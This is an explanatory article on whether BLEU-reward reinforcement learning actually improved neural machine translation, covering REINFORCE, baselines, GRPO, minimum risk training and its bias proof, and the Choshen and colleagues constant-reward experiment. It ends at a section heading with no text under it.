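# Whether reinforcement learning gains in neural machine translation came from the reward

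## How a translation model is trained, and how BLEU becomes a reward

In neural machine translation, a single neural network takes a sentence in one language and produces a sentence in another. Researchers train these networks on large collections of human translations. From about 2015, many of them added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the network produces translations, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The usual score was BLEU, which papers in the field already reported, and it usually went up a little. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) found a similar rise when every output received the same reward, which suggested that the scores had contributed little. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland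 and Kreutzer (2021) ran a wider set of experiments and disagreed. Much of the dispute is about what one training update does to a table of probabilities.

### Probabilities for the next token

A translation model produces a sentence one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network takes the source sentence and the tokens produced so far, and computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, sets out:

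$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

Suppose a human translator rendered the German sentence "Der Ausschuss stimmt morgen über den Vorschlag ab" as "the committee will vote on the proposal tomorrow", which is the reference translation. The model has so far produced "the committee will". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only four tokens can come next: "vote" with probability 0.5, "decide" with 0.25, and "meet" and "rule" with 0.125 each. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

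Supervised training feeds the model the reference translation word by word and adjusts the network's parameters to make each next reference token more probable. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of $-\log P$ over the reference tokens and would be zero if the model gave every reference token a probability of one. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the numbers that enter the softmax. For each token, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other. In the example, one step pushes the number for "vote" up in proportion to 0.5 and the number for "decide" down in proportion to 0.25, even though "the committee will decide on the proposal" would be an acceptable translation.

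Training repeats this over the whole collection of sentence pairs. Ranzato and colleagues used about 153,000 pairs, and *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) used about 24 million for Chinese–English. All later training starts from the resulting model, called the pretrained model.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

The system still has to use these probabilities to choose a sentence, and there are too many possible sentences to check them all. Stahlberg notes that with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe.

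Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each position. It is fast, but it cannot undo an early choice. Suppose one opening word has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while another has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first and ends with a translation of probability 0.18, missing one of probability 0.36.

Beam search reduces the problem by keeping the *k* most probable partial translations at every position instead of one. With *k* = 2, it finds the better path in this example. Ranzato and colleagues say it usually adds one or two BLEU points and takes at least *k* times as long. Beam search can still miss the most probable translation, but a more exhaustive search often gives worse translations, because the model's most probable sentence is frequently not a good one. A system's BLEU score therefore depends on both the model's probabilities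 and the search method.

### What BLEU measures

BLEU computes the fraction of an output's word sequences that also occur in the reference translation, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four fractions, called precisions, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the system outputs "the committee will vote on this proposal tomorrow", with "this" where the reference has "the". Seven of its eight words appear in the reference, as do five of its seven word pairs, three of its six triples and two of its five four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.595. The lengths match, so there is no length penalty, and the BLEU score is 59.5 on the 0-to-100 scale that papers use.

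"The committee votes on the proposal tomorrow" renders the German at least as well but scores only 42.4. The word "votes" breaks most of the longer sequences, and the output is a word short, which lowers the score by another 13%. BLEU is a crude proxy for quality on any one sentence. Researchers normally report it for a whole test set, pooling the counts over thousands of sentences, which averages out some of this noise.

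The reward has to be computed for each sentence, but plain BLEU gives an output exactly zero if it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, however good the output is otherwise. Wu and colleagues therefore start every count from 1 instead of 0 when they compute the reward, and multiply the result by the length of the reference. Training thus maximises a quantity similar but not identical to the published score.

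Ordinary training cannot use either version directly. It calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, but BLEU depends only on the finished words. If a parameter change moves the probability of "vote" from 0.50 to 0.51, greedy decoding outputs the same sentence and BLEU does not change. If a larger change makes "decide" more probable than "vote", BLEU jumps. The slope is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it does not show which way to adjust the parameters. Ranzato and colleagues add that finding the string of words that maximises BLEU in a given context is itself a hard combinatorial search.

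### From score to update

The same paper gave two reasons for using reinforcement learning that later work kept repeating. First, supervised training maximises the probability of the next reference word, but researchers judge the finished system by BLEU, so it seemed sensible to train on BLEU itself. Second, a model in supervised training always continues from correct reference words, but in use it continues from its own output, including its mistakes. Training on its own outputs ought to make it more robust to this second problem, which is called exposure bias.

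Reinforcement learning gets round the missing slope by changing what training maximises. Instead of the BLEU score of one output, the objective is the average score over all the outputs that the model might produce, each weighted by its probability:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $r(y)$ for the reward, the sentence-level BLEU of output $y$ against its reference. The reward for each output is a fixed number, so only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, and they change smoothly with it.

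The sum runs over far too many sentences to compute, but a piece of algebra makes it manageable. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, and a random sample can estimate an average. Methods that work this way go by the name of policy gradient, "policy" being the reinforcement-learning word for the model's probabilities over its next choice. The basic version is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*:

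$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(r(y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $b$ is a baseline, which we can set to zero for now. Williams proved that, with a single learning rate for all parameters, the average of these updates points exactly along the gradient of the expected reward, although any single update can point in a completely different direction.

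In each update, the model draws a translation at random, token by token, according to its own probabilities. Say it draws "decide" at the fourth position and ends up with "the committee will decide on the proposal tomorrow". A program compares this with the reference and returns a BLEU score of 0.5. The update then adjusts the parameters to make this whole translation more probable, by an amount proportional to 0.5.

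At the fourth position, the arithmetic is nearly the same as in supervised training, except that the sampled token replaces the reference token as the target and the reward multiplies the result. The number for "decide" goes up in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. The number for "vote" goes down in proportion to 0.25, although "vote" is the word in the reference. Averaging over many samples corrects this, because translations with "vote" tend to score higher and so produce larger updates. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer, like many others, used one sample per sentence, so the model may seldom or never return to the same position in the same sentence.

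The whole sentence also gets only one score. The same 0.5 multiplies the update at all eight positions, so the seven tokens that match the reference get no more credit than the one that does not. Some researchers tried to fix this with reward shaping, which gives each token the change in BLEU that adding it causes. Wu and colleagues also describe a choice between drawing outputs at random, as here, and taking them from beam search, which gives more accurate but less varied translations.

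Training with BLEU as a reward requires a model that can already translate. Ranzato and colleagues could never get plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start within a reasonable time. At every step, a random model is roughly choosing among all 10,000 or so words in the vocabulary, while a good language model on their data is choosing among about 50. Pretraining makes reinforcement learning feasible, but it also means that nearly all the translations sampled, and therefore rewarded, already had a fairly high probability under the pretrained model.

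### The baseline, and GRPO's group average

BLEU is never negative, so with $b = 0$ training pushes up the probability of every sampled translation that scores above zero, though by less for a poor translation than for a good one. A translation loses probability only when training raises the probability of others.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the sign of some updates. If recent outputs have averaged 0.55, the translation with "decide", which scored 0.5, is 0.05 below average. The update now lowers the number for "decide" and raises the other three, "vote" most of all. Kiegeland and Kreutzer use a running average of past rewards as the baseline, and say this shifts rewards from between 0 and 1 to between about −0.5 and 0.5. Ranzato and colleagues instead fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the network's internal state. Minimum risk training, a related method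 that compares several sampled translations of the same sentence, builds in a similar effect.

In theory, the baseline $b$ does not change the average update, provided it does not depend on the output just sampled. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's outputs is zero, and multiplying it by $b$ still gives zero. A good baseline makes individual updates less erratic. Williams had no theorem for choosing one, and could report only a general belief that comparing each reward with an estimate based on past rewards worked better. In a short run with few samples, however, there may be a large difference between raising the probability of every sampled output by varying amounts and raising some while lowering others, and the theory of averages gives little indication of how large.

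Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematical model DeepSeek-Math, is a later form of the same idea. It samples a group of outputs for one input and uses the group's own average as the baseline. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a study of training with rewards that a program can check, states the rule for the *i*-th output in the group:

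$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

This value takes the place of $r(y) - b$. For example, a model might write eight answers to a mathematics problem, earning a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every value is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. GRPO also limits how far an update can move the probability of a token, and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

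### Mode, entropy, peakiness and temperature

The last pieces of vocabulary describe how certain a model is, and the four tokens after "the committee will" are enough to define them.

The mode is the most probable token, here "vote". Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. It is the sum of $-p \log_2 p$ over the tokens, or 1.75 bits here. It would be 2 bits if all four tokens were equally probable, and 0 if one were certain. Peakiness is how much probability lies on the few most probable tokens. Choshen and colleagues track it using the probability of the mode, the total probability of the ten most probable tokens, and the entropy, which falls as peakiness rises.

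Temperature is a setting that divides the numbers entering the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it.

| Temperature | "vote" | "decide" | "meet" | "rule" | Top two together | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.909 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.750 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.369 | 0.261 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.631 | 1.94 |

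The order of the tokens is the same in every row, so greedy decoding gives the same translation at any temperature. Beam search may not, because it compares products of probabilities across positions, and the ranking of those products can change when the distributions sharpen. Sampling changes the most. At a temperature of 0.5 the model draws "meet" or "rule" about one time in eleven, compared with one in four at a temperature of 1. In reinforcement learning, these sampling rates determine which alternatives ever receive a reward.

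Reinforcement learning can also make a distribution more peaked, but unlike a temperature setting, it can sharpen some positions and leave others alone, and it can promote "decide" over "vote" or the reverse. It also gives the model thousands of further updates on its own outputs, which might help with exposure bias regardless of the rewards. The reward often adds no new data. *RL in NMT*, an introductory blog post from Heidelberg University, points out that researchers mostly applied the method where reference translations were available and simulated the reward from them, and that supervised training could use those same references directly. A rise in BLEU after such training may therefore not have come from the information in the reward.

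## The gains reported from 2015 to 2018, and what the methods optimised

Researchers who trained translation models on BLEU had good reason to credit the reward for their gains. BLEU rose in nearly every experiment, and in the three studies that swapped one reward for another, which scores improved depended on the reward. But the gains shrank as the starting models got better, and most experiments changed something else along with the reward.

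### Five studies

Ranzato and colleagues overcame the failure of plain REINFORCE with a training schedule called MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce). After ordinary supervised training, MIXER applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps the supervised loss for the words before them. After some epochs, it extends REINFORCE two or three words towards the start, and it repeats this step until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence. Early in this process, the model is given a correct beginning and has to supply only the ending. They tested MIXER on a small recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, using German and English subtitles of TED talks.

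In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) reported the largest gains of the period. They further trained an existing recurrent model with minimum risk training (MRT), drawing up to 100 translations of each sentence. BLEU rose by between 5.2 and 7.2 points on five Chinese–English test sets, compared with about 1.5 points for English–French and English–German. They suggested that the Chinese–English gains were larger because those test sets have four reference translations per sentence instead of one, and because Chinese differs more from English in structure than French or German do, so the model can learn more from a reward for whole sentences.

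In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described a far larger recurrent network, trained on 36 million English–French and 5 million English–German sentence pairs. After supervised training converged, they refined it with their own reward, GLEU. This metric counts the sequences of one to four tokens that the output shares with the reference, divides this count separately by the total number in the output and in the reference, and takes the lower result. They subtracted the mean reward of 15 sampled translations from each reward, and kept the supervised loss in the objective with a small weight.

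*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) compared five ways of training on whole sentences, mostly with convolutional networks. The best, called Risk, closely resembles MRT but takes 16 candidates from beam search instead of sampling them at random. Wu, Tian and colleagues used REINFORCE on Transformers, which were then replacing recurrent and convolutional networks.

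| Study | Method | Languages | BLEU before | BLEU after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | MIXER | German–English | 17.74 | 20.73 | +2.99 |
| Shen and colleagues | MRT | Chinese–English, mean of five test sets | 31.75 | 38.14 | +6.39 |
| | | English–French | 29.88 | 31.30 | +1.42 |
| | | English–German | 16.45 | 18.02 | +1.57 |
| Wu, Schuster and colleagues | REINFORCE with GLEU | English–French | 38.95 | 39.92 | +0.97 |
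| | | English–German | 24.67 | 24.60 | −0.07 |
| Edunov and colleagues | Risk | German–English, older recurrent model | 23.93 | 26.68 | +2.75 |
| | | German–English, convolutional model | 32.23 | 32.84 | +0.61 |
| | | English–French | 40.58 | 40.95 | +0.37 |
| Wu, Tian and colleagues | REINFORCE plus supervised loss | English–German | 27.02 | 27.48 | +0.46 |
| | | English–Chinese | 34.12 | 34.63 | +0.51 |
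| | | Chinese–English | 24.29 | 25.04 | +0.75 |

Test sets and scoring conventions differ between rows, so only the change within a row means much. The small changes are probably not noise. Edunov and colleagues trained their German–English convolutional models five times from different random starts, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1, much smaller than the gain of 0.61. The Google scores are averages of eight models, and Wu, Tian and colleagues averaged theirs over at least five runs.

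### Swapping the reward

The best evidence that the content of the reward mattered comes from an experiment Shen and colleagues ran mainly to choose a loss function. They trained the same Chinese–English model with MRT on three metrics, BLEU, TER and NIST, and scored each result on all three. TER counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, so lower is better. NIST is similar to BLEU but gives more weight to rarer word sequences.

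| Reward used in training | BLEU | TER | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

Training on TER improved TER by seven points but slightly lowered BLEU. If MRT raised BLEU merely by giving the model more practice on its own translations, training on TER should have raised BLEU too. However, the model trained on BLEU ended with a better TER than the model trained on TER, which fits this argument less well. Shen and colleagues attribute that result to the difference between scoring single sentences, as training does, and scoring a whole test set.

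Ranzato and colleagues saw something similar in text summarisation, where the usual score is ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's word pairs that the output contains. Training MIXER on ROUGE-2 raised that score from the supervised model's 13.01 to 16.22 but lowered BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80. Training it on BLEU raised both scores, BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to about 15.1. The summaries were short headlines, so the task was quite different from translation, but the method was the same. Edunov and colleagues also trained headline models with Risk on three versions of ROUGE in turn. For each version, the model trained on it scored highest on it, though never by more than about 0.7 points.

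Two other observations by Shen and colleagues support the view that the gain came from the reward. First, BLEU on held-out data peaked after about 20 hours of supervised training and then fell sharply, so continuing that training would not have produced the gain. Second, two human evaluators compared outputs for 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced which. One judged the supervised translation worse in 54% of cases and better in 22%, and the other judged it worse in 53% and better in 25%.

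Shen and colleagues put the reference translation into every set of samples, where it always earned the best possible score. Part of each update therefore taught the model to prefer the human translation to its own, which is close to supervised learning. Edunov and colleagues left the reference out because they found that it could destabilise training by teaching the model to give low probability to nearly everything while still ranking the reference slightly higher. A later study of MRT, *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), also left it out. However, the reference was presumably also among the samples when Shen and colleagues trained on TER, and BLEU did not rise then, so its presence alone cannot account for the gain.

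### Smaller gains on stronger models

Edunov and colleagues applied Risk to two models on the same German–English task. The older recurrent model started at 23.93 and gained 2.75 points. The convolutional model started more than eight points higher and gained 0.61. Some training details differed between the two, so the comparison is not fully controlled, but the gain was also smaller from a higher starting score on English–French. An improved decoder raised the supervised score there from 40.58 to 41.02 and reduced the gain from Risk from 0.37 to 0.20.

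This is weak evidence against the reward, since a better model leaves fewer errors to correct. But the strongest systems gain only a few tenths of a point, and other changes in training or decoding can easily produce a gain that large.

Some of the reported gain came from combining the reward objective with the supervised loss. Risk with five candidates raised the convolutional model from 32.21 to 32.45 on its own, and to 32.85 when combined with the supervised loss. Wu, Tian and colleagues gained 0.2 to 0.4 points from REINFORCE alone and another 0.2 to 0.3 from adding the supervised loss. They described the method as highly unstable and credited the added loss with stabilising it.

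The gain also depended on how the model was pretrained. Edunov and colleagues compared models pretrained with and without label smoothing, a technique that discourages the model from putting all its probability on the reference word. Training with Risk added 0.64 to the smoothed model and 0.33 to the other. They thought a less sharp distribution was a better starting point. That could be because a flatter distribution offers more varied candidates to compare, or because it has more room to become sharper. Only the first explanation necessarily gives the reward a role.

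Training on the model's own output could also explain the gains. Ranzato and colleagues compared MIXER with Data as Demonstrator, a method without a reward that sometimes feeds the model its own previous word instead of the reference word but always trains it to predict the next reference word. On German–English it reached 20.12 BLEU, a gain of 2.38 points over the supervised model, compared with 2.99 for MIXER, so most of the improvement on this task was available without a reward. Data as Demonstrator did not help in summarisation, where it scored 12.18, compared with 13.01 for the supervised model and 16.22 for MIXER.

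### Google's result, and the human ratings

Wu, Schuster and colleagues found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning overlapped with the gain from changing the decoder. Plain beam search favours short translations, because every added word lowers the total probability. They corrected for this by adjusting scores for length and penalising translations that neglected part of the source sentence. On English–French development data, a modest version of these corrections raised the supervised model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU, but raised the model refined with reinforcement learning only from 32.0 to 32.2. Reinforcement learning therefore added 1.7 points with plain beam search and 0.8 with the better decoder.

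They inferred that the refined model had already learned to translate the whole source sentence. The model could plausibly have learned this from the reward, because GLEU takes the lower of its two fractions and an output with a missing clause does badly on one of them. But the refinement stage changed more than the objective. It also ran for another 400,000 steps on English–French, without dropout, the random switching-off of parts of the network that they had used to prevent overfitting. They gave no result for the same extra training with an uninformative reward.

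The team also asked people to rate translations from 0 to 6. The system they tested combined eight models, and refinement raised its BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16. Its average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44, while human translations averaged 4.82. The team listed three possible reasons why the ratings did not improve: 500 sentences may have been too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not track what readers value. Because the ratings cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning improved anything but the metric, they left it out of their experiments on Google's own production data.

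The ratings do not settle what caused the rise in BLEU, although sceptics of the method often bring them up first. A model that learned the quirks of BLEU or GLEU from its reward would gain BLEU without pleasing readers, and one might expect the same result from a change that had nothing to do with the reward.

### Which parts of the recipe helped

Wu, Tian and colleagues tested the components of reinforcement learning by switching them on and off. Sampling outputs at random beat taking them from beam search by 0.16 to 0.28 points, and they concluded that variety mattered more than accuracy. Edunov and colleagues had found the opposite for Risk. The two findings can both hold because Risk compares many candidates for each sentence, which gives it some variety even with beam search.

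Reward shaping changed BLEU by at most 0.05, and a learned baseline changed it by at most 0.04. Both should help a model learn more from its rewards, so these small effects are a little odd if the information in the rewards was driving the gains. Wu, Tian and colleagues suggested that the baseline made little difference because the model's probabilities were already so concentrated that one sampled translation represented the rest well enough.

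Adding training text helped much more than any of this. For Chinese–English, sentences that existed in only one of the two languages were translated by models and added to the training data. Supervised training on the larger dataset raised BLEU from 24.29 to 26.13, and reinforcement learning added another 0.60.

One experiment in that series used Chinese sentences that had no English translations. Without human references for computing BLEU, it used the supervised model's own beam-search translations as references and scored sampled translations by their similarity to them. Training on these sentences raised BLEU from 24.29 to 25.22, while reinforcement learning on sentence pairs with human references had reached 25.04. Rewarding similarity to the model's own output thus did at least as well as rewarding similarity to a human translation. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the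 reward, because the sentences were new to the model and the objective still included a supervised term. Supervised training on the original pairs plus the machine-translated ones reached 25.31 with no reward, so the new text may explain most of the rise. But the model cannot have learned from human references on the added sentences, since they had none.

A researcher at Heidelberg University concluded more bluntly from the same study that reinforcement learning brings only marginal improvements over well-tuned baselines, and that the largest part of the progress comes from the additional text. Large gains had appeared mainly when researchers combined the reward with a supervised objective or tested the model on a different kind of text from the one it had learned on. Without these conditions, the researcher wrote, the expected improvements vanish.

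The critic also thought it hasty to dismiss baselines, which had helped in other studies, and complained that Wu, Tian and colleagues had ignored the number of samples per sentence. When a program can compute the reward for any output, researchers can score many translations of one sentence and average the updates to make them less noisy.

One of the critic's examples was *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017), in which the model receives a score for a single translation of each sentence but no reference. If such a model is moved to a different kind of text, say from parliamentary debates to news, the scores are its only information about what a good translation of news looks like. The reward then provides more new information than one that repeats, less precisely, references the model has already trained on. But training with any reward would also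 give the model practice on news sentences.

### How minimum risk training works

Minimum risk training (MRT) produced the largest gains in the table, but it does not quite maximise the expected reward, as its name would suggest. In statistics, risk is the expected loss, so when the loss is minus the BLEU score, minimising risk is the same as maximising expected reward. Some researchers also call REINFORCE minimum risk training when they use it for this purpose, so Choshen and colleagues call the method described here contrastive MRT.

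For each source sentence $x$, the program samples a set $S$ of translations and usually removes duplicates. It computes the reward $r(y)$ of each one. It then raises the model's probability for each translation to a power $\beta$ and divides by the total, so that the resulting weights $Q$ sum to one within the set. The objective is the average reward under these weights:

$$\tilde{R}(\theta, S) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, r(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

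Whole translations can easily differ in probability by a factor of a million, so with an exponent of $\beta = 1$ a single sample would often take nearly all the weight. Shen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005, which gives a translation a million times more probable than another only about 7% more weight. With $\beta = 0.1$ it would get four times the other's weight, and their BLEU score dropped sharply at that value. A value of 0.0001 also did worse than 0.005, since the size of the update is proportional to $\beta$.

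Differentiating the objective gives the direction of the update:

$$\nabla_\theta \tilde{R} = \beta \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the weighted average reward of the set. Suppose the set contains two translations with nearly equal weights, one scoring 0.7 and the other 0.5. The average is about 0.6, so the update raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. If the other translation in the set had scored 0.3 instead of 0.7, the update would have raised the probability of the one scoring 0.5. Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore describe the rescaling as a kind of baseline.

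If every translation in the set earns the same reward, then each $r(y) - \bar{r}$ is zero and MRT does not change the model. In REINFORCE without a baseline, by contrast, even a constant positive reward raises the probability of whatever the model samples. Choshen and colleagues used REINFORCE for their constant-reward experiment, and MRT could not produce a similar result. The gains that Shen and colleagues reported must therefore have depended on differences between rewards. It is less clear whether those differences had to be meaningful, since random rewards would differ too.

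Other groups quickly adopted the method. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes a translation competition system that used it with BLEU, and gives the length of the outputs relative to the references beside each score. The lengths are useful because BLEU penalises short outputs, so a system can sometimes gain points just by producing longer ones.

### The proof that MRT is biased

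Choshen and colleagues proved by counterexample that optimising the MRT objective can give a different result from maximising expected reward. The objective resembles an estimate of expected reward that uses a few samples in place of all possible translations, and researchers sometimes presented it as such an estimate.

Their example is a model with three possible outputs and a single parameter $t$, between 0 and 0.5. Output A has probability $t$ and reward 1. Output B has probability $2t^2$ and reward 0. Output C has the remaining probability, $1 - t - 2t^2$, and reward 0.5. The expected reward is

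$$R(t) = t + 0.5\,(1 - t - 2t^2) = 0.5 + 0.5t - t^2$$

Raising $t$ makes the best output more frequent, but it also makes the worst output more frequent, at an increasing rate. The slope of $R$ is $0.5 - 2t$, which reaches zero at $t = 0.25$, where the expected reward peaks at 0.5625.

Now let MRT train this model with two samples at a time and $\beta = 1$. Suppose that $t$ is already at its best value of 0.25 and the model draws A and C. Their probabilities are 0.25 and 0.625, which become 0.286 and 0.714 after rescaling, so the weighted average reward is 0.286 × 1 + 0.714 × 0.5 = 0.643. A slight increase in $t$ would raise this average, so the pair pushes $t$ up. Pairs that include B push it down. Multiplying each push by the chance of drawing the pair gives the average update:

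| Pair drawn | Chance of drawing it | Slope of the MRT objective | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0625 | −0.889 | −0.0556 |
| A and C | 0.3125 | +0.735 | +0.2296 |
| B and C | 0.1563 | −0.778 | −0.1215 |
| The same output twice | 0.4688 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | +0.0525 |

The total should be zero, because $t$ is already at the optimum. It is positive, so MRT moves $t$ past the optimum. The average update reaches zero only near $t = 0.295$, and with small enough steps MRT settles there from any starting point above zero.

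The error arises because MRT rescales by dividing by the combined probability of the two outputs drawn, which differs from pair to pair and changes with $t$. Each update also treats the pair as given, although changing $t$ changes which pairs the model will draw. This second problem also prevents MRT from maximising the average value of its own objective, which peaks at about $t = 0.32$ in this example.

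At $t = 0.295$ the expected reward is 0.5 + 0.1475 − 0.0870 = 0.5605. The bias has reduced it by 0.002, or about 0.4% of the maximum. A model that began at $t = 0.1$, with an expected reward of 0.54, would still achieve 91% of the possible improvement.

Choshen and colleagues add that one could redefine the parameter to put the two values arbitrarily far apart. Doing so would not change the probabilities of A, B and C at either point, so the rewards would still be 0.5625 and 0.5605. Other examples may lose more reward than this one. The proof sets no upper limit on the loss and does not estimate it for a real translation model. Such a model has millions of parameters, and Shen and colleagues used up to 100 samples per sentence in their experiments, instead of two.

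REINFORCE follows the gradient of expected reward on average. The proof shows that MRT does not, so the method's objective does not guarantee that its gains reflect higher expected reward. But a biased objective still uses the reward. In the example, exchanging the rewards of A and B reverses every slope in the table, and giving all three outputs the same reward reduces every slope to zero. The proof alone therefore does not show that the gains were independent of the reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept that MRT is biased but note that this has not hindered its success in practice, and their own BLEU scores in 2021 supported this.

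The proof also covers only some of the results. It extends from MRT to Risk, the objective used by Edunov and colleagues, because both rescale probabilities within a set of candidates. MIXER, Google's refinement and the randomly sampled version used by Wu, Tian and colleagues all use REINFORCE, so the case against the reward there has to come from experiments.

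## The case that a more peaked distribution explains the gains

Choshen and colleagues trained a translation model with REINFORCE and BLEU as the reward, then repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output. BLEU rose by 0.42 points with the BLEU reward and by 0.41 with the constant one. They suspected that training had mainly raised the probability of tokens that were already likely, which they call the peakiness effect, and that this had improved the score.

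### The constant-reward experiment

The experiments used a six-layer Transformer pretrained on German–English text from the 2015 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition. Pretraining took about a week on four GPUs and ended after ten consecutive evaluations without a rise in BLEU on a separate development set. Reinforcement learning then ran for about another week on sentences from the same training data, with the same stopping rule.

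The reward came from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets*, and it scores each token separately. If the model has produced "the committee will" and draws "decide" as the next token, it then randomly samples 20 ways to finish the sentence. The reward for "decide" is the average BLEU score of those 20 translations against the reference. This gives the model more precise information than a single score for the whole sentence, but a sentence of 25 tokens needs about 500 completions.

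The constant reward needs no completions and no reference translation. In theory it should not change the model on average, for the same reason that a baseline does not. The results on the 2014 news test were:

| Reward | BLEU | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 30.31 | |
| BLEU | 30.73 | +0.42 |
| Constant, always 1 | 30.72 | +0.41 |
| Several other reward functions | 30.73 to 30.84 | +0.42 to +0.53 |

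Choshen and colleagues describe the improvement as very stable across metrics, trials and pretrained models. Its size is also about what one would expect from earlier work. When Yang and colleagues used BLEU as the only reward, their Transformer gained 0.19 points on English–German and 0.34 on Chinese–English, so the reinforcement learning in Choshen and colleagues' study does not appear unusually weak.

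When Shen and colleagues changed the reward under minimum risk training (MRT), by contrast, BLEU varied by more than six points. The training method may explain the difference, since REINFORCE with positive rewards raises the probability of everything the model samples and MRT does not.

One older result fits poorly with the idea that this general push produces the gain. Yang and colleagues varied the number of completions per token for a recurrent model, using a reward that combined BLEU with a score from a second network. With 20 completions, BLEU rose by about 1.8 points on Chinese–English. With 5 or 10, the model either failed to improve or could not train stably, which they attributed to the noisier reward. If the content of the reward hardly mattered, the added noise should have done less harm.

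The equal gains from the two rewards show that something other than the information in BLEU can raise the score by 0.4 points. That something may not have been peakiness, because reinforcement learning also differed from pretraining in other ways. Pretraining used the RMSprop optimiser and batches of 100, while reinforcement learning used Adam and batches of 256. Yang and colleagues also followed each reinforcement learning update with a supervised update on the reference translation, because training was unstable without it. Choshen and colleagues copied most of Yang and colleagues' settings but do not say whether they kept this step. If they did, both of their runs included further supervised training.

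The stopping rule may also have contributed. Training keeps whichever version of the model scores best on the development set, and with several versions to choose from, even random changes can produce one that scores slightly higher. If no version beats the pretrained model, training returns that model unchanged, as happened when Choshen and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold.

### How much more certain the model became

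To measure peakiness, Choshen and colleagues took 1,000 positions in sentences from the pretrained model and another 1,000 from the model after reinforcement learning. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. If these figures are in bits, the drop is roughly equivalent to going from 11 equally likely tokens to 7. The probability of the most likely token also shifted upwards, but they show this in a plot and don't give an average.

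The two samples of positions were independent, so sampling error could explain some of the difference, but probably not much. Even if entropy had a standard deviation of 2 across positions, the difference between two averages of 1,000 positions would have a standard error of only 0.09.

A more serious gap is that these measurements cover the model trained on BLEU but not the one trained on the constant reward. If peakiness explains both gains, it should have increased by similar amounts in both models. The evidence that a constant reward makes a distribution more peaked comes from a separate simulation of single updates.

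Entropy should also fall if the reward worked, because a model that learns from its scores that "vote" is the right word should put more probability on it. Separating the two explanations requires knowing whether sharpening the distribution raises BLEU when the model has learned nothing new.

### Four reasons for doubting the reward

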